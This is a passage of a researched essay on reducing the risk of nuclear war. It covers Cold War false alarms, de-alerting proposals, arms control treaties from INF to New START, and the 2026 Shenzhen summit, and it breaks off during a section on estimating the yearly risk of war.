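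Norway's foreign ministry had told Russia and other countries in December that the launch would take place within a period of several weeks. The notice reached Moscow, but the bureaucracy did not pass it on to the radar crew. The crew reported the rocket to their superiors, and the briefcase that links the Russian president to the nuclear command was activated. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

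Some accounts overstate the danger by calling this the closest the world has come to nuclear war since 1962. The radar was tracking one rocket, satellites watching the American missile fields showed no launches, and relations with the United States were good. Yeltsin also had reasons to be seen with the nuclear briefcase, since the war in Chechnya was going badly. Sceptics doubt that anyone came close to recommending a launch. Still, the alarm reached the president, and Russian leaders would have reacted less calmly to the same report during a crisis.

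The 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet strategic missiles, so Norway sent notice of its research rocket as ordinary diplomatic mail, and the process failed at the last step. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers of both countries would share warning data on launches, but they never opened it. More than 140 states, but not China, have joined the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, which calls for notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia and China have a separate agreement with each other, as do India and Pakistan.

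### What still operates in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that several Cold War agreements to prevent miscalculation remain in force, including the one from 1971. Because the contacts that support an agreement can decline while it remains in force, the table lists what each agreement requires separately from what governments have done recently.

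| Agreement | Main duty | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Immediate notice of dangerous nuclear incidents; advance notice of some launches | In force, according to Kommersant |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Safe distance, no mock attacks, yearly review | In place in December 2023, according to the Naval Institute |
| Helsinki, 1975, and Stockholm, 1986 | 21, later 42, days' notice of large exercises | Replaced by the Vienna Document, which Russia has largely stopped carrying out |
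| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Permanent link for notices | Does not depend on New START, but has lost that treaty's traffic |
| Launch notification, 1988 | 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Does not depend on New START; Russia said in 2023 that it would go on giving notice |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one exercise a year | No expiry date; present practice unclear |

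The naval agreement shows the difference best. In April 2016 Russian jets passed the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic at an estimated 30 feet above the water, low enough to leave wakes. The two navies met in Naples that June and reaffirmed the agreement, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports. They met again in Newport in 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy (2018), in Moscow in 2018. But Moss finds gaps of several years between some of the meetings, and in February 2017 a Russian jet passed within 200 yards of another American destroyer at more than 500 knots. Anthony and colleagues expect such encounters to become more frequent as more navies operate far from home. They also point to coastguards and cyberattacks on ships, which the 1972 agreement does not cover.

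## Alert levels, false alarms and taking missiles off alert

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast can arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based missile needs. Blair, the former launch officer, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that these flight times shaped the American procedure for ordering a launch, which dates from the early 1960s. Planners wanted a president to be able to respond before the incoming missiles destroyed the command system. The procedure makes launch on warning possible, a policy American officials call "launch under attack".

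### Thirty minutes

Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, published a timeline in which an American satellite detects the heat of a Russian missile one minute after launch. Blair estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. The launch sequence for the older Minuteman II took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The table fits these figures into a 30-minute flight, with rough times for assessment and briefing.

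| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russian missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust heat and send the data to several command centres at once |
| 1 to 5 | Officers judge whether the detection is genuine |
| 5 to 10 | Officers reach the president and describe the attack and the possible replies |
| 10 to 20 | The president decides |
| 20 to 25 | The order goes out, and launch crews check it and fire |
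| 30 | Warheads land |

Officers want a different kind of sensor to confirm a warning before they trust it. The radars the United States built in the far north by the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, so they would detect the warheads roughly halfway through their flight. If launching missiles in response takes five minutes, a president who waits for the radars has at most ten minutes to decide. Deciding sooner would mean relying on satellites alone. In a submarine attack, detection, assessment, briefing and decision would all have to fit into about ten minutes.

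The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from the missiles in silos, because submarines at sea would survive an attack and could fire later. The physicist Richard Garwin argued at the end of the 1970s that being able to launch on warning would protect the silos cheaply, since Soviet planners could never count on catching the missiles in the ground. William Odom, a general on President Carter's national security staff, wanted to cancel the launch-on-warning option. According to the National Security Archive's summary (2019), he thought the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and their explosions might destroy other American missiles arriving later. His superiors did not take his advice. Odom's argument considerably weakens the case for launching quickly, but it doesn't apply to other targets, such as bases and command posts.

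### November 1979: a test in the live system

The false Soviet attack of 9 November 1979 appeared on screens at the Pentagon, at bomber command headquarters and at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that runs missile warning from Colorado. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the explanation a distortion. NORAD's computers were running a test of software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

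Checks of the radars and satellites ended the alarm after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Some officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Afterwards, NORAD stopped running training tapes on the main system.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply's tone was insulting, but he was more troubled by his own side's complacency because he believed false alarms were not rare.

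The best-known story about this alarm may partly describe another one, on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. Gates attributed the false alarm to the exercise tapes, and the Archive dates the call to 9 November. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the two numbers fit the June 1980 alarm much better. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and could easily have merged the two.

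### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. Each message had the same form as a real warning but listed 000 incoming missiles. In June 1980 a chip that cost less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what followed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

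At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at the bomber command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines, which he could do on his own authority. NORAD reported within about three minutes that no sensor had detected anything. But the bomber command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31, and a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine missiles at 2:37. Soon afterwards a screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed.

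By then every command post was convinced the data were false, but at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference at the second-highest level of alarm, one step below bringing in the president. A Senate report described this as a way of making sure everyone knew there was no threat. At 2:51 the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, by which time real missiles would have landed.

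Technicians then put the computers back into the faulty arrangement to find the error. On 6 June the false numbers returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but the bomber command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Podvig rejects the view that people saved the situation from a machine in these events. Officers could see from the satellite and radar data that nothing was coming, yet they followed their checklists because a number had appeared on a screen. No checklist told them what to do when they did not trust the display. He thinks the problem could be worse if an AI system produced the display, because calling NORAD would help little if NORAD could not explain the result either. His criticism is well supported for 6 June, when the officers had good reason to expect false numbers. It is weaker for 3 June, when starting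 the engines was a precaution that the bomber command could reverse.

Podvig notes that the chip does not quite account for a display of six missiles on 6 June, or for one of 9,000 in a brief earlier incident on 28 May. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that tests had not made the suspected circuit fail again. NORAD changed the format of the test message and switched to a backup computer. Brown warned that some unrelated fault might cause another alarm, and he relied on "human safeguards" to stop it. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if real Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false numbers, or if relations had been worse.

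### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Over the next few minutes it reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the system's command centre, south of Moscow.

The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor, where it looked like rocket exhaust. The computer checked the signal and rated the warning highly reliable.

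Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust a system that had only recently entered service. He later said he had not been certain. Soviet ground radars could not check the warning until many minutes into the flight, when any real warheads would have risen above their horizon. The radars then detected nothing.

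In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked and the errors arose in the computers between them and the screens, so officers could tell the alarms were false by checking the sensor data. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and for several minutes the only evidence against the alarm was its implausibility. Petrov's judgment therefore mattered more than that of most officers in the American cases.

Petrov had no power to launch anything. Officers above him could examine the same satellite data and wait to see whether the radars confirmed an attack, and any launch would have needed an order from the leadership. The popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes too far, and Podvig also calls the story a bit more complicated. But the alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down the Korean airliner, and a report from Petrov that the attack was real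 would have gone to leaders already worried about a surprise attack.

### Bush and Gorbachev stand down

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and President George H. W. Bush feared that Moscow might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced nuclear cuts without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev responded eight days later.

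| Forces | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers | 280 off alert | Heavy bombers off alert, with their weapons in storage |
| Long-range land-based missiles | 450 Minuteman II off alert | 503 off alert |
| Short-range weapons on land | Withdraw from abroad and destroy all ground-launched ones | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in normal circumstances | Off surface ships and multipurpose submarines, into central storage |
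| Air-defence warheads | None announced | Separate from their missiles; store them and destroy some |

The American bombers and missiles had been on alert for more than 30 years, and the day after Bush's speech their crews received the order to stand down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Technicians disabled the Minuteman II missiles by pinning open a safety switch in each silo, but the more modern Minuteman III stayed on alert. Both governments already planned to retire many of the missiles they stood down, so they gave up little by doing it early.

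The withdrawal of short-range weapons probably did more to prevent unauthorised use. These weapons were numerous, close to possible battlefields and held by junior commanders. The United States had nearly 5,000 of them deployed overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying around 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the Soviet short-range weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992.

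In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would mean destroying almost 75% of Soviet short-range warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out, according to an excerpt from the Center for History and New Media. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed the pledges in January 1992 and added that Russia would destroy a third of its short-range weapons at sea and halve those for aircraft. In 2007 a Russian general reported that Russia had cut these weapons by 50% in the air force, 60% in missile defence and 30% on submarines.

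Nobody outside Russia could check these figures. The 1991 pledges involved no inspections, and estimates of the original Soviet stock ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a gap almost twice the size of the whole American deployment overseas. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not reported what had happened to several kinds of weapon. Russia still had about 1,850 short-range weapons in 2017, and in 2023 it announced it was moving some to Belarus. Bush's pledges did not cover American bombs for aircraft based in Europe, and these also remain.

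The two governments announced their steps in parallel instead of negotiating a treaty, which would have taken years. This let them act within days, while Moscow still had firm control of the weapons. The drawback was that either side could reverse its steps without breaking any legal promise, and the other might not find out.

### Aiming at the ocean

In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The United States aimed its missiles at the open ocean instead. Russia said it had removed the targets from its missiles' flight plans.

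The change helps if a missile launches through a technical fault, because the warhead should then fall into the sea. It hardly delays a deliberate launch. The computers at the launch sites still store the wartime targets, and Blair estimated that crews could restore them in about ten seconds. He also believed that a Russian missile launched without a target would return to its wartime one automatically. If so, the agreement would not protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch. Neither side can verify the other's settings. The agreement also doesn't help in a false alarm, because a leader who orders retaliation will also order the missiles aimed at real targets.

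### Making the delay physical

In 1997 Blair and two Princeton colleagues, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, proposed changes that nobody could undo from a keyboard. Writing in *Scientific American*, they suggested doing to the Minuteman III what technicians had done to the Minuteman II. With a safety switch pinned open, a launch crew cannot fire the missile until someone drives to the silo and removes the pin. If 50 teams each needed three hours per silo, including travel, restoring 450 missiles would take 27 hours. (These figures are invented.)

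Removing warheads and storing them elsewhere creates a longer delay, because crews need days or weeks to put them all back. The three wanted the United States to begin with the warheads that most threatened Russian silos. Russia kept its missiles ready to launch on warning because it feared losing them on the ground, so reducing that threat would make it easier for Russia to do the same. They also proposed lengthening the preparations a submarine crew must complete before firing.

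Such ideas have also had support from outside the disarmament movement. According to the National Security Archive, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" when he was running for president in 2000. As president, however, he left the Minuteman force on alert.

### The race back to alert

Opponents of taking missiles off alert worry about what would happen in a crisis. If one government starts putting its missiles back on alert, the other will see trucks arriving at the silos and may conclude that war is coming. It will then do the same. Whichever side finishes first can attack the other's missiles before they are ready to launch, so both have a reason to start early and perhaps to fire before the other side catches up. A cautious leader might also delay putting missiles back on alert, even when it is necessary, for fear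 of starting this race.

If both sides race to put their missiles back on alert, how much the leading side could gain depends on how many warheads each of its missiles carries. Suppose each side has 400 missiles in silos and can return 100 a day to alert, and one side starts a day early. If it aims two warheads at each silo, 100 missiles with one warhead each can destroy at most 50 silos, so it uses up more missiles than it destroys. With six warheads each, the same missiles could destroy up to 300 silos. The race is therefore most dangerous when silo missiles carry many warheads, as some Russian ones do.

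The strongest reply to this objection is that a submarine hidden at sea can take a day to prepare its missiles without the enemy destroying it, so a side that loses the race on land can still retaliate. The Soviet Union sought similar assurance on land through a system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions had occurred and the leadership could not be reached, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. In theory, a leader with such a system can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. Blair was uneasy about leaving so much to automation and so few people.

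Verification is harder to solve. A satellite cannot see a pin inside a silo, and inspectors cannot visit a submarine at sea without revealing where it is. Supporters of de-alerting propose inspections at short notice, with seals or sensors that show whether anyone has tampered with a disabled missile. They also point out that refitting hundreds of warheads takes days and many vehicles, so cheating on a large scale would be visible. This approach works reasonably well for land-based missiles, but inspectors need access to the silos, and American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's missile bases since 2020.

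The invented figures used earlier were a 0.3% yearly risk from false alarms and a 2% yearly chance of a serious crisis. If de-alerting removed nine-tenths of the false-alarm risk, it would lower the yearly risk by 0.27 percentage points. The race to re-alert would cancel that gain only if it raised the chance of a crisis ending in catastrophe by 13.5 points, say from 30% to 43.5%. However, most of the dangerous false alarms would come during crises, when both sides might already have put their missiles back on alert. If de-alerting helps only with the third of the risk that arises in calm periods, an increase of 4.5 points would cancel the gain. The case for de-alerting is therefore much stronger if governments can agree to leave the missiles disabled during a crisis, although that is when they will find it hardest to do so.

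A government can also keep its missiles ready but stop planning to launch them on warning. This avoids the race and needs no inspectors, but the other side cannot know about the change, and a frightened leader could reverse it at once. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. Congress later requested a study of ways to give the president more time to decide, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

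### Alert levels today

American bombers have stayed off routine nuclear alert since 1991, but nearly all of the 400 Minuteman III missiles remain ready to fire within about a minute of an order. Submarines on patrol in range of their targets need about 15 minutes. Russia keeps much of its land-based missile force at similar readiness. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

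Britain, which keeps one missile submarine at sea, has said since the 1990s that its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. China long stored its warheads apart from its missiles. But it has been building warning satellites and new silos, and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning.

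## Cuts in the number of weapons

The cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 were part of a much larger reduction. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 now.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,200

The American stockpile peaked first, at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet Union overtook it in the late 1970s and had about 40,000 by 1986, when the United States had about 23,000. Most of the world's other warheads at that time were retired and waiting for dismantling. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's latest estimates, reported by Outlook India (2026), are 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States and 620 for China. Russia and the United States together hold about 86% of the world's warheads, which implies a world total of about 12,200.

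A deployed warhead sits on a missile or at a bomber base, and a stored one lies in a depot until someone loads it. A retired warhead is intact but will be taken apart. SIPRI's count for January 2025 separates the three:

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,718 | 2,591 | 1,150 | 5,459 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,477 | 5,177 |
| Seven other countries | 424 | 1,181 | 0 | 1,605 |
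| World | 3,912 | 5,702 | 2,627 | 12,241 |

None of the treaties that took effect required anyone to destroy a warhead. They limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and each government decided what to do with the warheads it no longer needed. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, before START I came into force. The end of the Cold War and the parallel announcements of 1991 therefore probably explain more of the early decline than the treaties, although the treaties made the decline harder to reverse.

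### What the treaties counted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a violation. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Crews burned the rocket motors, blew missiles up or sawed them apart while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could first remove the guidance equipment and the nuclear explosive from its missiles.

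Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was similar to that of a banned one, so American inspectors were allowed to X-ray containers leaving the factory. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

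START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, but the official count could differ from the real number. Negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the largest Soviet one, so that analysts could count silos in satellite images and multiply. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 bombs. To remove a silo from the count, a country had to blow it up or dig it out, then leave the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it. For the same reason, the Americans chopped up B-52 bombers with a falling steel blade and left the pieces in the desert. Both sides met the limits by December 2001.

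New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot see, but still counted each bomber as one warhead. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. There the inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers that hid their design. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one such missile. Over two years, the chance would have been 88%.

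Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, though he promised to respect the limits.

### Securing the Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four countries. About 1,900 long-range warheads were in Ukraine alone, more than Britain, France and China had together. Congress let the Pentagon spend $400 million in the first year on a programme proposed by the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme paid for safer railway wagons to carry warheads, fences and alarms at depots, and machinery to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. By November 1996 all the warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had been moved to Russia. By the programme's own count, more than 7,600 warheads were eventually taken out of service.

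The United States also bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, by the official estimate enough for 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted it, and between 1993 and 2013 it fuelled about a tenth of American electricity. The programme addressed a real danger of theft, which the cuts themselves had made worse for a time, because withdrawing thousands of warheads meant moving them through a country in disorder. In December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a parked car. That was too little for a bomb, and nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete Soviet warhead. Nobody knows how many thefts the programme prevented.

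### Damage and probability

A smaller arsenal does less damage if war comes, but whether it also makes war less likely depends on which weapons are cut. Advocates of cuts often don't distinguish between these two effects when they say that fewer weapons mean less danger.

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe is 1% and a war would kill 500 million people. The expected toll is then five million deaths a year. Cuts that halved the deaths in a war would lower this to 2.5 million, an enormous gain. But a war that kills 250 million people is also a catastrophe, so the yearly risk would still be 1% and the risk over a century 63%. Deaths would also fall more slowly than warheads if planners kept the most important targets and dropped the rest. The number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, but about 3,900 are still deployed, and a hundred of them used on large cities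 could kill millions.

The number of weapons is also a poor guide to the chance of war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the world had about 29,000 warheads, less than half the 1986 total. Cuts can lower the chance of war in more limited ways.

Cutting the number of weapons reduces the risk from accident and theft. If each weapon has one chance in 100 million of causing a nuclear explosion in a given year, then 10,000 weapons carry a yearly risk of 0.01%, and 2,000 carry 0.002%. In practice, some weapons are more dangerous than others. A warhead on a bomber or near a border is more exposed than one in a guarded bunker, so withdrawing exposed warheads lowers the risk more than scrapping the same number from storage.

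The INF Treaty eliminated missiles that left leaders very little time to think. The American Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes, compared with half an hour for a missile from the United States. This gave Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack good reason to worry. By giving leaders more time to decide, destroying a few hundred of these missiles could reduce the risk of inadvertent war more than destroying thousands of slower ones.

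Inspections may also help by making each side less likely to overestimate the other's forces. Around 1960 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, when it had only a handful, and the United States built up its own forces partly in response. Officers who count each other's warheads are less likely to make such mistakes, and the two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START before the suspension. Inspections work slowly, through their effect on budgets and war plans, and it is hard to point to a crisis that they calmed.

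### Why warheads per missile matter

A missile with many warheads is both a strong weapon for a first strike and a tempting target. As in the race back to alert, suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, but now give each warhead an 80% chance of destroying it. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the pair destroys 96% of the silos it attacks. If every missile carries m warheads, one attacking missile destroys on average

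m × 0.96 / 2 = 0.48 × m

enemy missiles. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker destroys nearly five missiles for each one it fires. The attacker comes out ahead when m is more than about 2.1, and the total number of weapons does not appear in the formula.

The table applies this to two equal sides, counting only missiles in silos. The attacker targets as many silos as it can, firing two warheads at each.

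| Missiles on each side | Warheads on each side | Attacker's warheads left | Defender's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with one warhead each | 1,000 | 0 | 520 |
| 100 with ten warheads each | 1,000 | 800 | 40 |
| 200 with one warhead each | 200 | 0 | 104 |
| 20 with ten warheads each | 200 | 160 | 8 |

Cutting the ten-warhead force by 80% preserves the advantage of striking first, but spreading the same 1,000 warheads over 1,000 missiles removes it. Spreading them moves the ratio F/S in the earlier calculation closer to 1, so a leader would need to be surer of an attack before firing first made sense.

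Real forces are less fragile than this, because both countries also have submarines at sea. And 40 surviving warheads could still destroy the attacker's main cities, so the attacker would be "ahead" only in a narrow sense. Still, military planners did think in these terms. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which arguably makes it the treaty best aimed at reducing the probability of war. It never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002. A simpler agreement, in force from 2003 to 2011, limited warheads but had fewer checks than START I. The United States later reduced its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each by its own decision, but Russia kept missiles with several.

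### Can the numbers be too low?

Deep cuts could also add risks. With 20 missiles on each side, as in the last line of the table, the defender keeps about eight warheads, and an attacker with good missile defences might hope to stop them all. Hidden weapons also matter more when arsenals are small. A secret stock of 50 warheads adds about 3% to an arsenal of 1,550, but if each side has only 20, it gives the cheater three and a half times as many as its rival. In 2009 Schelling warned that in a world without nuclear weapons, many countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, so any crisis could set off a race to rearm.

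The usual reply is that a force's safety depends on whether the enemy can find it, not on its size. Britain has about 225 warheads and France about 290, and nobody seems tempted to attack either first, because each keeps a missile submarine at sea. The table also supports this reply, since a defender with 200 single-warhead missiles has more warheads left after an attack than one with a thousand warheads packed ten to a missile.

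A country with one submarine on patrol could lose its whole deterrent to an accident or to a new way of finding submarines. This risk is a strong argument against cutting to a few dozen weapons, but a weak one against cutting to several hundred well-hidden ones. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each and could cut a long way before the argument applied to them. China has fewer weapons and therefore more reason to worry about this risk.

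### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments agreed to in 2021, and they negotiated no replacement. Kommersant reports that Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but that Washington did not want to restrain itself while China was building up its arsenal. The offer did not include the treaty's inspections or definitions.

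Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed press reports of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months. They doubted that it meant much, because without agreed definitions each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. American officials denied that the deal existed. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that by late September there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. That is mildly reassuring, but additions could be hard to see. Lewis expects American submarines to start carrying more warheads on their missiles, and thinks the navy could reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each submarine under the treaty.

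The United States could also put warheads back on some of its land-based missiles, which can carry up to three each. By the formula above, going from one warhead to three would raise the number of enemy missiles that each American missile destroys, on average, from 0.48 to 1.44. The American total would still be far below its Cold War level, but those missiles would again create an incentive to strike first.

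Each side blames the other for the loss of the treaties. RIA Novosti reported that Putin said on 1 October that the United States had left the arms control agreements and Russia had not. The United States did withdraw from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. But Russia pulled out of START II and suspended New START, and the United States said it left the INF Treaty because Russia had already broken it.

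The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement over who should join. The United States wants China to take part, and Russia says Britain and France should then join too. China refuses while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. SIPRI estimates that China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, although SIPRI's latest figure of 620 is only 20 above its figure for January 2025. A common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China expand its arsenal, while equal percentage cuts would keep it smaller than the other two, so it is hard to see what numbers all three countries could accept.

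### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. Their declaration covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the text published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three countries reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say they "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on nuclear weapons and no start date for the dialogue. The White House posted the declaration the same day as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

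The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time" and proposed mechanisms for preventing crises and communicating during them. It also reports that Trump said the three countries should jointly prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Putin spoke about trade, energy, food and AI governance. At the start of the meeting, Trump had said the three were "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. The declaration did not mention reducing the number of weapons.

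Putin told reporters afterwards that the leaders had discussed preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to a transcript in the Russian newspaper Zavtra. He also acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence about nuclear war positive but asked for action on disarmament.

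That sentence comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's meeting in Geneva in November 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START I. It may have helped, but Reagan and Gorbachev also both wanted cuts and went on to negotiate in detail. The five original nuclear powers issued the same sentence in January 2022. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.

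A dialogue on nuclear risks could still be useful without limiting the number of weapons. Before the summit, Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested that the United States and China begin with regular talks, a pause in nuclear tests, exchanges of information and advance notice of major exercises. Outlook India also quotes him as expecting informal restraint instead of a treaty in the near term. China could accept such steps without agreeing to a ceiling on its arsenal, and they would address the risk of war more directly than a ceiling would.

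## How far the yearly risk of nuclear war fell

There is no estimate of the yearly risk from 1962 to compare with a later one. The literature review in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* lists only nine studies that model or quantify the chance of nuclear war, and the oldest dates from 1981. Judging whether the risk fell therefore requires using later estimates, the record of crises, and how each measure works.

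### Multiplying the steps of a crisis

In 2008 Hellman divided one path to nuclear war into steps and multiplied their probabilities. He counted three events in about 50 years that might have led to a major crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three did, the Cuban Missile Crisis, so he used 33% for that step. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use at 10% to 50%. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% yearly risk of some nuclear use by this path. If between a tenth and a half of such uses grew into full-scale war, the yearly risk of catastrophe by this path would be 0.02% to 0.5%.

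Most of the uncertainty lies in the chance that a major crisis turns nuclear, and the men who managed the Cuban crisis disagreed about it. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had seen no real risk of one. If such a crisis happens once every 50 years, Kennedy's odds give a yearly risk of 0.7% to 1%, and Bundy's give 0.02%. Kennedy may have been including non-nuclear war, which would explain part of the gap. But Bundy's figure looks too low, because the Americans did not know in 1962 that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, a fact that became public only in 1992. McNamara later said that the troops would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an American invasion.

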